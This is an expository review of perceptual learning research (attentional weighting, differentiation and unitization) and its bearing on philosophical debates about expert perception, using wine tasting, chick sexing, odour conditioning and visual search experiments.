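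Across the tasks, trained participants were more sensitive than untrained ones to the relevant dimension and less sensitive to the irrelevant one, as weighting predicts. Compared with training having no effect, the data were about 11 times more probable if training caused the gain in sensitivity and about 6 times more probable if it caused the loss. The researchers excluded 39 people who failed to learn the categories, 38 of whom had been sorting by tail length. This might have exaggerated the gain, since the people who remained may have been better at judging tail length from the start. It is harder to see how the exclusions could have produced the loss.

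De Leeuw and colleagues tested people immediately after training, so their participants may still have been attending to the features that had just mattered. Folstein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own that is more relevant to lasting change, because the advantage was just as large after several days without sorting. In another experiment, they scanned people who had learned to sort pictures of cars made by blending other cars. According to *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality*, the participants were reporting the cars' locations during the scan, not sorting them. Cars that differed along the trained dimension still produced less similar responses in visual cortex than cars that differed along the other one. These results are unlike the change that depends on the rule a person is using at the time, though several days is still short compared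 with a wine taster's career.

Whether the results apply to wine depends partly on whether its dimensions are separable. Op de Beeck, Wagemans and Vogels found in *The Effect of Category Learning on the Representation of Shape* that learning to sort shapes improved discrimination of the relevant dimension relative to the irrelevant one, but only when people could already process the two dimensions separately. In wine, sweetness tends to mask bitterness and astringency. A novice who perceives tannin and sweetness as one overall harshness or smoothness has no separate tannin dimension to attend to. A course might have to teach that novice to tell the two apart, through differentiation, before attentional weighting could help.

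### Why a wren looks different

These experiments measure discrimination, but tasters report a change in how things seem. The philosopher Susanna Siegel's argument about such changes resembles Rosenthal's argument from wine. Siegel asks us to imagine someone hired to cut down all the pine trees in a mixed grove. At first another person has to point out the pines. After some weeks, the worker spots them immediately, and they look different than they did on the first day. Connolly, in *Perceptual Learning and the Contents of Perception*, restates the argument with wrens, which look different to someone who has learned to recognize them.

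Siegel argues that the worker's visual experience itself changes, not just an accompanying feeling of familiarity. On Siegel's view, visual experience changes only if what it represents changes. The best candidate for that change is that the experience now represents the trees as pines. If so, people perceive "high-level" properties such as being a pine or a wren, as well as "low-level" ones such as colour and shape.

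Rosenthal and Siegel both infer a new representation from a change in what an experience is like. Rosenthal takes it to be a thought about the experience, and Siegel takes it to be part of the perception itself. Attentional weighting threatens both inferences. If the worker now attends more to the trees' bark and less to their height, the pines may look different because the worker perceives their bark more distinctly. Explaining the change would then require neither a perception of the kind *pine* nor a thought about seeing one.

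The philosopher Richard Price made this reply to Siegel in 2009, suggesting that people attend to a pine's distinctive features after they learn to recognize pines. Connolly thinks the change in attention comes first. In the model he borrows from Goldstone and two colleagues, people begin by attending to things more or less randomly, much as infants flail their arms before they can control them. If looking at a bird's plumage happens to help someone distinguish wrens from other birds, they become more likely to look at it again, and they stop looking at features that don't help, such as the tail. They need not be aware that their attention has changed, so they may notice only that wrens have started to look different.

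The order matters because it lets the new look come before the ability to recognize wrens. Someone who has never learned to play tennis may hit a good backhand by accident while defending themselves from a ball. Similarly, Connolly argues, a person who cannot yet recognize wrens might happen to attend to one just as a birdwatcher does. The wren would then look the same to both of them. If that is possible, the new look does not depend on recognizing wrens, and Siegel cannot use it to show that perception represents them.

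This assumes that attending in the same way is enough to make the wren look the same, which Siegel would deny. She could accept that the beginner sees the plumage more clearly but insist that the bird still does not look like a wren to them. The sorting experiments don't settle this, because a change in sensitivity is compatible with either view. They do show that practice can change how much a feature counts, which is the most easily tested part of Connolly's explanation.

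### Whether attention changes appearance

Connolly's account also requires attention to change how things look, not only how people judge them. In *Attention Alters Appearance* (2004), Carrasco, Ling and Read tested whether attention changes the apparent contrast of a pattern, which is how strongly its light and dark parts seem to differ. Participants kept their eyes on a central point while two striped patches appeared briefly, one on each side. Just before the patches appeared, a small cue flashed near one of their positions, drawing attention there without eye movement. Participants then reported which way the stripes tilted on the patch with the higher contrast.

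When the two patches had the same contrast, participants tended to choose the one near the cue. The other patch had to have more contrast for the two to seem equal. The researchers concluded that attention had made the cued patch look stronger. Asking about tilt helped to disguise the experiment's focus on contrast.

The main criticism is that the cue affected participants' decisions and not what they saw. People who are unsure which patch has more contrast may choose the one that has just caught their attention. In 2008, Keith Schneider and Marcell Komlos asked participants whether two patches had the same contrast instead of asking which had more, and found no convincing sign that the cue altered appearance. Carrasco and colleagues had already tried to rule out this kind of bias by asking some participants which patch had less contrast. Participants with a habit of choosing the cued patch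 should have chosen it here too, but they tended to choose the other one. Carrasco and colleagues later also reported an effect with same-or-different questions. The dispute has the same form as the one over the judgment-only explanation of wine expertise.

If Carrasco and colleagues are right, it is more plausible that a taster who attends to tannin finds the wine more tannic. But the cue in their experiments draws attention to a place for a fraction of a second, whereas attentional weighting lasts for days at least and applies to a dimension, such as tannin, wherever it occurs. Their result therefore doesn't show that a permanent habit of attending to tannin would have the same effect on every glass.

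### Concepts in perception

Berger and Rosenthal's *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts* offers an explanation, missing from Connolly's account, of how people perceive high-level properties. On their view, mental qualities are enough for seeing a brown patch or a rounded shape, but seeing a dog as a dog also requires the concept *dog*, the same concept people use when they think about dogs. The qualities normally prompt the concept, somewhat as a premise leads to a conclusion, although they are not themselves thoughts.

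Berger and Rosenthal do not discuss people who learn to recognize birds, but their account applies easily to such cases. A beginner and a birdwatcher looking at a wren could have the same mental qualities, even if only the birdwatcher's perception included the concept *wren*. Their qualities might also differ, for instance because the birdwatcher attends to the plumage. Berger and Rosenthal can therefore accept all the experimental findings on weighting and still hold that concepts contribute something more.

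They argue that clusters of low-level qualities are not enough. Perceiving that there is a dog in the room supports the thought that there is a mammal in the room, while perceiving only a collection of doglike features does not, since a mannequin of a dog could have them too. This is a good reason to think that concepts have a role in perceiving, but it isn't a reply to Connolly. A realistic mannequin may look exactly like a dog to someone who knows what it is. Two perceptions can therefore support different conclusions even when the things perceived look the same, and Connolly is trying to explain only how things look.

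The account also complicates Rosenthal's argument from wine, because it implies that a student who learns to apply the concept *oaky* to the wine may come to perceive the wine as oaky. Rosenthal can reply that this makes a conscious difference only if the student has a suitable higher-order thought about the new perception. But that reply relies on higher-order thought theory, so the wine example could no longer serve as independent evidence for the theory. Rosenthal would also have to give up the claim that the student's first-order states stay the same.

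### Telling novices where to look

Chick sexing is a useful test of how much a concept contributes to expert perception. Hatcheries want to know the sex of chicks a day after they hatch, when males and females look almost identical. Professional sexers train to tell them apart, and Connolly cites their own estimate that it takes about 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent accuracy. He treats the skill as a clear case of learning by undirected trial and error, in which sexers learn to attend to the right features without knowing that they do.

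In a 1987 study, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar asked whether novices could skip much of this process. They showed photographs of chicks' genital regions to people who had never sexed chicks, and they did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers then gave the novices brief written instructions for finding a small bump and judging whether it was rounded, as opposed to flatter or pointed. With these instructions, the novices did about as well on the photographs as experienced sexers did.

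This supports Connolly's view that much of the skill is attending to the right place. It gives less support to the idea that people need to learn the skill blindly, since a few sentences did much of what months of practice would otherwise do. Photographs also leave out the hardest part of the job, handling a live chick and finding the right spot within a second or so. The months of training may be largely for learning to do this.

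The novices also needed concepts. They had to understand *rounded* and *flat*, and to connect those shapes with *male* and *female*. Without that connection, they might have seen the bump clearly and still not known what to answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in judgment alone. The study also cannot show that the instructions permanently changed the weight the novices gave to the bump, because following an instruction for a few minutes requires only a temporary shift of attention.

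But all of these were concepts of chicks, and the novices already had them. The instructions told them nothing about their own visual experiences. So the study doesn't support the idea that people need new concepts of their own sensory states to acquire a perceptual skill. It doesn't refute Rosenthal's theory either, since that theory is about what it is like to see the bump, and Biederman and Shiffrar measured how often people gave the right answer.

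The philosopher John Campbell notes that a concept that picks out a kind of object, such as *dog*, may cause someone to attend to one thing rather than another, but so might a person pointing at it. Likewise, a wine teacher can introduce the word "tannic" or give students two glasses that differ only in tannin and let them find the difference. If both methods lead students to attend to tannin equally, and the wine then tastes the same to both groups, the concept affected the taste only by directing attention.

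To make this comparison, experimenters would have to check that both groups gave tannin the same weight. They could estimate the weights with Nosofsky's rule, but similarity ratings would be a poor basis for the estimate because they may reflect how people think of their experiences. The mistakes people make in picking which of two glasses matches a third would be a better basis, since on Rosenthal's own theory these mistakes depend on people's mental qualities, whether or not people are aware of those qualities.

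## Differentiation: learning to tell apart what seemed the same

Attentional weighting changes how much a perceived difference counts. If two wines have the same position on every dimension a drinker perceives, all the differences in Nosofsky's rule are zero, and no change of weights can make the wines less similar. The drinker first has to become able to tell them apart, a change called differentiation.

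The psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson set out the idea in 1955, in *Perceptual Learning: Differentiation or Enrichment?* On the enrichment view, the senses deliver much the same sensations throughout life, and learning adds memories and associations to them. William James's claret drinker, who relies on remembered dinners and names, fits this view. The Gibsons thought learners instead begin to respond to features of the stimulus that they had not before. One of their examples was the wine taster, who they said discriminates more of the chemical variables in the wine than a novice does.

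In their experiment, people studied a coiled scribble for a few seconds and then went through a pack of cards looking for exact copies. Other scribbles in the pack had more or fewer coils, were more stretched out, or faced the other way. At first people accepted some of these as copies. They made fewer mistakes each time they went through the pack, although nobody told them which answers were right.

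Goldstone's 1998 review applies the term "differentiation" to dimensions as well as whole stimuli. A taster differentiates two stimuli by learning to distinguish similar odours, and two dimensions by learning to perceive tannin separately from acidity.

In practice, it is hard to show that someone perceives no difference at all. A drinker who scores at chance may still register a faint difference, which could become detectable if given more weight. Interpreting an improved score requires knowing what the score measures.

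### What a discrimination score measures

A person's internal response to the same odour varies from one sniff to the next. Suppose the average responses to two odours differ by 1, and the responses to each have a spread (standard deviation) of 2. Dividing the difference by the spread gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.5.

In a two-interval choice, the experimenter presents both odours in random order and asks, for example, which was the stronger. The best policy is to pick whichever produced the larger response, and this fails when chance variation reverses the order. If the responses follow a bell curve and vary independently, then

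proportion correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The √2 is there because the taster compares two variable responses. With a d′ of 0.5, the taster should be right about 64 per cent of the time. If training raises d′ to 1, the figure is about 76 per cent.

| | Difference between averages | Spread | d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 64% |
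| Training halves the spread | 1 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| Training doubles the difference | 2 | 2 | 1 | 76% |

The last two rows describe different changes in the taster but show the same score. An experimenter who sees only the rise from 64 to 76 per cent can't tell whether the odours now produce more distinct responses or more consistent ones.

The taster might improve without any change in the sensory cells. The "responses" in the formula are whatever the taster's decision depends on, which may combine signals from many cells. Suppose a novice's decision depends on the summed activity of two groups of cells. In the first group, the average responses to the two odours differ by 1, with a spread of 1. The second group has the same average response to both odours, with a spread of about 1.7, so it adds only noise. The spread of the total is √(1² + 1.7²), or about 2, which gives the novice a d′ of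 0.5. If the novice learns to ignore the second group, d′ rises to 1, even though every cell responds to the odours as before.

### Better signals or better use of them

Vision researchers have argued for decades over these two kinds of explanation. *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* describes both. In the first, training sharpens the tuning of neurons in the primary visual cortex. Each of these neurons responds most to lines at one orientation, and sharper tuning would make its response change more with each degree of tilt. In the second, the neurons keep their tuning and a later decision stage learns which of them to rely on. Researchers call this second process reweighting. Its weights differ from Nosofsky's because they apply to the outputs of neurons, which the perceiver need not know about, rather than to perceived dimensions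 such as tannin.

Barbara Dosher and Zhong-Lin Lu developed the reweighting explanation in the late 1990s. In 2005 they and Alexander Petrov tested it with a computer model that had fixed sensory representations and learned only by adjusting the connections from them to a decision. People who practised judging the tilt of patterns improved, but did worse again whenever the background noise changed. The model matched both results. This showed that reweighting could be enough to explain them, though not that the brain works this way.

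Law and Gold (2008) studied what changes in the brain as monkeys learn to judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps turn what the animal sees into a choice of where to look. As the monkeys improved, the responses to motion changed in LIP but hardly at all in MT.

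The readout explanation resembles Rosenthal's account of the student who learns to tell oboes from clarinets, but it doesn't require higher-order thoughts. On this explanation, a taster's sensory cells may have distinguished two wines all along, and training only let the taster use the difference. But a stage that weighs signals to decide which way dots are moving doesn't have to represent the monkey as seeing the dots, as a higher-order thought would.

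Rosenthal also can't equate sensory states with activity in early sensory cortex. According to quality-space theory, a drinker who learns to distinguish two wines that she previously couldn't tell apart on any test has gained a difference in mental quality, whether her neurons became more sharply tuned or her brain made better use of their existing signals. The dispute about neurons therefore matters less to the philosophical question than it seems to, because either explanation, if it applies to wine, contradicts the claim that the student's sensory states stayed the same.

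### Location specificity and double training

The main argument that training changes sensory neurons used to be that improvement is often limited to the trained conditions. Someone who practises judging the tilt of lines in one part of the visual field usually loses the benefit when the lines appear elsewhere or turn by 90 degrees. *Decision-making processes in perceptual learning depend on effectors* notes that some improvements are even specific to the trained eye. Neurons in the primary visual cortex are similarly selective. Each responds to a small part of the visual field and a narrow range of orientations, and many respond more strongly to input from one eye. Neurons at later stages respond to larger regions, so one might expect a change there to help in more than one place.

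This reasoning had a weakness from the start, because specificity also fits the readout explanation. If a decision stage learns to rely on neurons that respond to only one location, the learning will be specific to that location too.

Xiao and colleagues (2008) then showed that much of the specificity depends on how people train. They had people practise judging contrast at one location and, as a separate task, orientation at another. The improvement in judging contrast transferred completely to the second location, even though practising orientation does not normally improve judgments of contrast. Neither a change confined to the neurons for the first location nor a change in how a decision stage weights those neurons' signals can explain this transfer.

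Studies continued to find specificity, however. Le Dantec and Seitz (2012), in *High Resolution, High Capacity, Spatial Specificity in Perceptual Learning*, trained people to find targets at 24 locations, which should have encouraged broad learning. Participants still did better at those locations than at 12 nearby untrained ones. According to *Within-quadrant position and orientation specificity after extensive orientation discrimination learning*, specificity tends to appear after long training on difficult tasks. That article also cites an experiment in which learning was no longer specific to a position once the researchers prevented adaptation, the weakening of the visual system's response to a repeated stimulus. Repeating one stimulus in one place thousands of times may therefore produce some of the specificity that researchers had attributed to where in the brain learning occurs.

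The question is still open. *The Effect of Double Training on Position Transfer of Learning* (Cochrane, Sekuler and Bennett, 2026) extends the double-training method from simple patterns to faces and textures. In *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, a recent study of contour detection, two monkeys practised for 15 days with contours at one orientation. When the researchers rotated the contours by 90 degrees, accuracy fell almost to its starting level, and the monkeys had to learn again over the following days. The study attributes this specificity to broad feedback gated by incoming signals. If that is right, behaviour can be specific to one orientation even though one of the signals behind the learning is not.

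### What recordings add

Recording directly from neurons avoids having to infer the site of learning from behaviour, but the results conflict. *Neuronal basis of perceptual learning in striate cortex* describes cats whose neurons in the primary visual cortex shifted towards finer stripes after training. It also notes that studies of primates had found little or no change at this stage and more at later ones. In one of those studies, training made neurons in MT more sensitive to the direction of motion, contrary to what Law and Gold found. Adab, Popivanov and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptual learning of simple stimuli modifies stimulus representations*, report that practice with noisy striped patterns had improved discrimination of those patterns by single neurons in V4, an area between the primary visual cortex and the areas that represent objects.

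All these studies compare neurons before and after practice, so they can't show that the neural change caused the improvement. Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, tried to produce the neural activity directly. People lay in a scanner and were shown no stripes. Their feedback improved when activity in their early visual cortex came closer to the pattern that stripes at a particular orientation would normally produce, but they did not know what the feedback was about. After several days, they were better at discriminating that orientation. Activity in early visual cortex can therefore start the learning, though the lasting change may be in later stages that adjusted to the repeated signals.

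More recent work suggests that several stages change together. In *Coordinated multi-level adaptations across neocortical areas during task learning*, mice heard a tone that indicated which texture was coming, felt the texture with their whiskers, and learned to choose a response based on it. With training, neural activity distinguished the textures better, and the interactions between touch cortex and the parietal cortex behind it became richer. The animals' facial movements also changed, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to move their whiskers more usefully. Similarly, a taster who learns to swirl and sniff properly gets a better sensory signal.

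Part of the learning seems to be closer to action than to sensation. *Decision-making processes in perceptual learning depend on effectors* reports that how people make decisions after visual training depends partly on which part of the body they use to answer. If training only sharpened visual neurons, it should help equally whether people answer with their hands or their eyes.

### Odours that became distinguishable after electric shocks

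An experiment on smell suggests that people do not need new concepts in order to differentiate. If they did, the higher-order account would gain support, whichever stage changes. Li, Howard and colleagues (2008), in *Aversive learning enhances perceptual and cortical discrimination of indiscriminable odor cues*, used pairs of mirror-image molecules. According to Yong (2008), in *The smell of danger*, twelve volunteers sniffed three bottles, two with one form of a grassy-smelling chemical and one with its mirror image, and tried to pick the odd one out. They were right 33 per cent of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing.

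The experimenters then gave the volunteers electric shocks with one form but not the other. Afterwards, the volunteers' scores more than doubled. They did not improve on a second pair of mirror-image odours that never came with shocks, so neither practice at the test nor general alertness explains the gain. Brain scans showed a parallel change in the posterior piriform cortex, which processes smells. The first pair produced similar patterns of activity there before the shocks and more distinct patterns afterwards, although the overall level of activity was the same.

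Nobody taught the volunteers a word or described a quality to look for. They may have come to think of one odour as "the one that hurts", but they already had the concept of pain. To apply that thought to the right bottle, they would first have to tell the bottles apart, so the thought is more likely to be a result of differentiation than its cause.

Before the shocks, the volunteers could not tell the two odours apart, but some part of their nervous system must already have responded to them differently, or the shocks could not have affected the two odours differently. Even so, the volunteers' forced guesses were right only 33 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. By the test that reveals unconscious mental qualities in Rosenthal's own examples, their smell states therefore had no relevant difference in quality before the shocks. This counts against a reading Rosenthal might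 offer, that the states differed from the start and the volunteers were merely unaware of it.

The amygdala, which is important for learning about threats, did not distinguish the odours as the piriform cortex did. *Learning to smell danger* (Li, 2014) reports that during conditioning the amygdala responded to both the odour paired with shock and the nearly identical one. Li proposes that the amygdala learns the association first, and the olfactory cortex then stores it as a lasting change in its response to the odour.

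Conditioning can also make discrimination worse. *Auditory aversive learning increases discrimination thresholds* (2011) reports that unpleasant outcomes made people worse at discriminating sounds, whereas rewards or mere exposure made them better. Li explained sharper discrimination by the survival value of telling a lion's scent from a housecat's, while the hearing researchers explained poorer discrimination by the survival value of reacting quickly to anything that resembles a known danger. Since such reasoning can explain either outcome, it gives little reason to expect one over the other in a new case, such as a taster who has learned to dread corked wine.

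People can also learn this way without shocks. Feng and Zhou (2019), in *Nostril-specific and structure-based olfactory learning of chiral discrimination in human adults*, used the same odd-one-out test but told participants the right answer after each trial. Participants sniffed through one nostril with the other pinched shut. They trained until they got at least 9 of 12 trials right in two consecutive sessions, which took about 12 days on average in the first experiment. Accuracy in the trained nostril rose from 36 to 70 per cent, but the same two odours remained as hard to tell apart as before in the other nostril.

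This is awkward for the view that the participants improved by acquiring a concept. People have one stock of concepts, and a thought about an odour, or about one's own smelling of it, should be available whichever nostril the odour enters. A defender can reply that the participants did acquire a concept but could apply it only when their smell states differed, and that these states differed only on the trained side. That may be so, but then the change in smell states explains the improvement that the concept was supposed to explain.

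In a second experiment, Feng and Zhou tested whether people had learned particular odours or something about the molecules. They screened 46 volunteers to find 12 who could not tell apart the two forms of carvone or of limonene. Carvone and limonene smell quite different but have similar structures. People who trained on one of these pairs also improved on the other, though less, and did not improve on a pair with a different structure. Feng and Zhou infer that the learning begins in or before the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell. They accept that participants might instead have learned to detect some subtle quality that the similar molecules share.

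Perceived strength can't explain the improvement. In the trained nostril, participants rated the odours they had trained on as weaker than before and the structurally similar pair as unchanged, yet they discriminated both pairs better. But earlier vision research is a reason for some caution about where the learning took place. The untrained nostril received no practice between the two tests, much like the untrained locations in early visual experiments. If participants had used it for an unrelated task with the same odours, as in double training, the learning might have spread to it.

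### Motion too weak to notice

In the smell experiments, people were trying to learn or had a strong reason to pay attention. Watanabe, Náñez and Sasaki (2001) tested learning without either. They gave people a demanding task with letters at the centre of a screen while dots moved in the background. Most of the dots moved at random, and so few moved in a common direction that participants could not see what that direction was. After many sessions, the participants were better at judging motion in that direction when enough dots moved together to make it visible, but they had not improved in the same way for other directions.

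According to Seitz, Nanez and colleagues' (2006) summary of this and later work, such learning can occur from mere exposure, without feedback or attention to the motion. This is a problem for theories in which a decision stage learns which neurons lead to correct answers, because the participants made no decisions about motion during the exposure.

Learning from exposure to motion whose direction participants could not report is the clearest case of differentiation without a higher-order thought about the relevant states. To learn by acquiring a concept of their own motion perceptions, participants would have had to apply that concept to those perceptions during the exposure. On Rosenthal's theory, applying it without noticing any inference would have made the perceptions conscious, but participants could not report the direction. Shibata and colleagues' participants were in a similar position,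 since they saw no stripes at all.

These findings are compatible with higher-order thought theory, since mental qualities that can exist without awareness can presumably also change without it. But they show that training can make a person's sensory states finer without any help from concepts of those states, so the theory's supporters can't assume that a wine student's new concepts come first. Unlike Watanabe's participants, wine students taste attentively and usually talk about what they taste, so concepts might still speed up or direct their learning.

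### Perceptual learning "at a conceptual level"

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual Learning at a Conceptual Level*, argue that even very simple visual learning has a conceptual part. They used two kinds of stimulus that can share an orientation but have little else in common. One was a patch of stripes. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to the orientation of such stripes. The other was a cloud of dots mirrored across an invisible line, which defined the cloud's orientation. Only later visual areas respond to that symmetry.

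Participants saw two stimuli in quick succession and judged which was tilted further clockwise. The difference in tilt grew or shrank with their answers until they were right about 79 per cent of the time, which is a d′ of about 1.16 by the formula above. Five days of practice with dots reduced the difference that 14 people needed to reach this accuracy by 43 per cent. If d′ rises in proportion to the difference in tilt, they were about 1.75 times as sensitive as before. The same people improved by 35 per cent with stripes, which they had not practised, and five more days of practice with stripes added almost nothing.

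Learning transferred less easily from stripes to dots. Practice with stripes at first improved performance with dots by only 16 per cent. Participants then spent five sessions on an easy task unrelated to orientation, judging which of two clouds had more dots. This brought the total improvement with dots to 35 per cent. In a separate group of five people who had not practised with stripes, exposure to the dots produced no reliable gain. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with two kinds of motion, one defined by brightness and the other by contrast.

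They conclude that training improves a representation of orientation itself, whatever physical pattern carries it. The groups were small, and failing to find a difference between 43 and 35 per cent is weak evidence that the transfer was complete. A less ambitious explanation is that the two kinds of stimulus may share a later visual stage at which learning helps both, since signals about stripes begin in the primary visual cortex but travel on to later areas.

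That explanation is harder to apply to learning that crosses from one sense to another. According to *A supramodal and conceptual representation of subsecond time revealed with perceptual learning*, people who practised judging very short intervals between sounds also got better at judging intervals between flashes, by about 60 per cent as much as if they had practised with flashes. When eight people combined the listening practice with an unrelated visual task, they improved with flashes as much as people who had practised with them, so what they learned was not specific to hearing.

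"Conceptual" in this research means that learning is independent of the particular stimulus. That is one mark of a concept as higher-order thought theory uses the term, since someone with the concept *clockwise* can apply it to stripes, dots or a clock. But Wang and colleagues speculate that their participants learned a statistical rule for weighting neural responses by how far each departs from its usual level. Nobody can combine such a rule with the concept *bottle* or infer anything from it, so it is not a concept in the theory's sense. The learning also tends to be specific to the trained task. Practice at judging a pattern's tilt does little to improve judgments of its brightness, even though the same person can think about both.

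If the participants acquired a concept, it was a concept of orientation, a property of patterns on a screen. A higher-order thought would need a concept of seeing a pattern at that orientation, and the training did not require one. The participants did need the concept *further clockwise* to follow the instructions, so they had to understand it on the first day. Their thresholds then fell by about 40 per cent over five days, although the experimenters introduced no new concept.

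## Unitization: learning to perceive parts as one unit

Practice can also lead to unitization, in which a person who once had to detect several parts separately comes to detect them as a single unit. Goldstone's 1998 review gives reading as an example. People identify words more easily than strings of letters that do not form words, but in one study this advantage disappeared after they had seen the same strings repeatedly. In the 1970s, the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase proposed that chess players acquire similar units, which they called chunks (recounted in Wenger and Rhoten, 2020, *Perceptual Learning Produces Perceptual Objects*).

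A faster response to a familiar group does not prove that someone has unitized it, because they may only have become quicker at checking its parts one by one. Having a name for the group does not prove it either. A traveller in Athens may know that a certain row of letters means "exit" and still have to read it letter by letter.

### Fifty days of visual search

Lightfoot and Shiffrin (1992), in *On the Unitization of Novel, Complex Visual Stimuli*, trained people to search for unfamiliar characters, each made of three short lines inside a frame. People had to check at least two lines to identify the target. They practised for 50 days on displays of one to eight characters.

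When the target was absent, each extra character in the display at first added as much as 240 milliseconds to the search. With practice this fell to about 80 milliseconds, but it took 35 to 40 sessions to level off.

People might have done this by finding an efficient order for checking the lines. To test this, Lightfoot and Shiffrin had the same people search for familiar characters among others that shared no lines with them. One line was now enough to rule out a character, so anyone checking lines should have sped up at once. Instead, people improved gradually over 15 sessions.

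*Understanding the Impact of Differentiation and Unitization on the Perceptual Features Learned* (Hendrickson, 2015) describes further tests that Shiffrin and Lightfoot published in 1997. When trained people searched for new characters built from the same lines, they were as slow as on their first day, so they had not simply become better at detecting the lines. Other people had trained with targets they could identify from one line. When the task changed to require a combination of lines, they lost all their gains and learned no faster than beginners.

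Lightfoot and Shiffrin conclude that the learned unit contains only the parts that help to tell the characters apart, rather than the whole character. People who had trained with frames did not get worse when the frames were removed, but people who had trained without frames became at least as slow as beginners when frames were added.

Even after 50 days, each extra character still added about 80 milliseconds, which suggests that people had to attend to the characters one at a time. By contrast, people can find a red shape among green ones about as quickly in a large display as in a small one. The learned units therefore did not work like basic visual features such as colour.

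### How fast separate checks can be

People who check parts separately might still check them all at the same time. To rule this out, an experimenter has to work out how fast such checking could be and show that people respond faster than that.

In *Unitization during Category Learning*, Goldstone (2000) had people learn to sort doodles made of five curved segments into two categories. If each letter stands for a segment, Category 1 contained only ABCDE, while Category 2 contained doodles that differed from it by one segment, such as ABCDZ and ABCYE. People therefore had to perceive all five segments to be sure that a doodle belonged to Category 1. In a comparison task, one segment was enough to determine a doodle's category.

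Suppose that p is the chance that someone has detected a given segment by a certain time. If they detect the five segments in parallel and independently, then

chance of having detected all five by that time = p⁵

If people have a 50 per cent chance of detecting each of five segments within 300 milliseconds, and they detect the segments independently, their chance of detecting all five in that time is only about 3 per cent. If they detect all five that quickly on 10 per cent of trials, they can't be detecting the segments independently at that rate. Checking the segments one after another would be even slower.

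Response times also include the time to press a key, which people do only once however many segments they check. Applying the formula to whole response times would therefore overestimate how long separate checking takes, making it too easy for people to beat the estimate. Goldstone separated detection time from the rest using a mathematical technique called Fourier deconvolution and a control task that did not require people to detect segments.

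In the Association for Psychological Science's *Believing Is Seeing*, Goldstone reports that after 20 hours of practice, people sorted the Category 1 doodle faster than they could have by detecting its parts separately. He compares the learned unit to a photograph. A picture of a crowd takes no more effort to develop than a picture of one person. Similarly, once someone has formed a complex unit, processing it takes no more effort than processing one of its parts.

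Hendrickson and Goldstone (2009), in *Perceptual Unitization in Part-Whole Judgments*, report that people still unitized segments that were separated by blank gaps or mixed with irrelevant segments. Unitization took longer when the unit had more segments, and there was no evidence of it when the order of the segments changed from trial to trial. The unit therefore seems to depend on a stable arrangement.

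### One detector or several linked ones

The formula assumes that how quickly someone detects one segment is unrelated to how quickly they detect the others. Alertness could violate this assumption, since a person who is more alert on one trial may detect every segment faster. If all five detection times always rose and fell together, the chance of having detected all five could be as high as the chance of having detected one. Beating the p⁵ limit therefore shows that people do not detect the segments independently, but it does not show that they have a single detector for all five.

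Welham and Wills (2011), in *Unitization, similarity, and overt attention in categorization and exposure*, describe another possibility, which Goldstone had also raised. Parts that often occur together may become linked, so that detecting one makes the rest easier to detect. Some researchers count a set of such links as a unit. Welham and Wills also cite a published caution about using Fourier deconvolution on response times.

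Hendrickson and Goldstone measured accuracy instead of response times. Forty-seven students learned to sort three-segment figures into categories that depended on a combination of two segments. They then saw a figure for one second, followed by one or two segments, and had to say whether everything in the second display had been in the first. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.36 with two segments and 1.23 with one. If they had compared the segments independently, they should have done worse with two, because they would have had two chances to make a mistake.

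The difference is small but in the direction that unitization predicts. However, unitization also predicts an advantage only for pairs of segments that had determined the category during training, and the results did not clearly show this.

Together, the experiments make it unlikely that practice only speeds up separate checks. They do not establish whether people acquire one detector or a set of linked ones. Either would change how people perceive the figures, so the perceptual learning account does not depend on which they acquire.

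### When practice joins and when it separates

Practice can both divide things, as in differentiation, and join them. Goldstone reconciles these effects by proposing that both fit perception to the task. People tend to separate parts that vary independently or matter to different degrees, and to unitize parts that often occur together and call for the same response.

Suppose every oaked wine a student tastes has notes of vanilla and toast, and the student only has to say whether each wine is oaked. The student has no reason to separate the two notes, because both always indicate the same answer. A winemaker who chooses how heavily to toast the barrels may need to judge the two notes separately, since one can change without the other.

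A 1994 experiment that Hendrickson describes supports the idea that the task matters. Rachel Pevtzow and Goldstone showed people the same figures but taught different people to sort them in different ways. People were faster at finding a group of lines within a figure if that group had determined the figure's category, even though they had seen other groups just as often.

Welham and Wills found that people may not need a task to unitize parts. Each of their checkerboards had 256 black and white squares, arranged at random except in one quarter, which contained a pattern that recurred in varying corners of other checkerboards. Some people only rated how attractive the checkerboards were. Afterwards, checkerboards that shared a hard-to-spot pattern seemed more alike to them. Welham and Wills had predicted this on the theory that exposure links a pattern's squares together. In a later experiment,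 people looked at such patterns more as training went on, whether they were sorting the checkerboards or rating them.

These results count against the claim that people unitize only what a task requires. But Welham and Wills measured similarity and eye movements, not how quickly people detected the patterns. Their participants might have attended more to the recurring patterns without unitizing them. Frequent co-occurrence may be enough for people to start linking parts, while a task affects which parts they join and how thoroughly.

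The order of learning matters too. In a 1997 experiment by Philippe Schyns and Luc Rodet, two groups learned to recognize the same three categories of cell-like pictures by the dark parts inside them. One group learned part X and part Y separately before the category that joined them. The other group learned the joined parts first. Both groups then saw a picture containing X and Y apart. The group that had started with the separate parts put this picture in the joined category 88 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the other group. The two groups seem to have perceived the joined parts differently.

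### Hearing a dominant seventh

A learner may have reason both to join the parts of something and to separate them. In C major, the dominant seventh chord consists of G, B, D and F, and a C chord often follows it. A hymn accompanist hears these notes together every week and responds to them in one way, by preparing to play C. By Goldstone's principle, the accompanist should come to hear the chord as a unit. A choir director needs to hear the notes separately to notice that the tenors are flat. Many musicians do both jobs and may hear the chord as a unit or pick out its notes, depending on the task.

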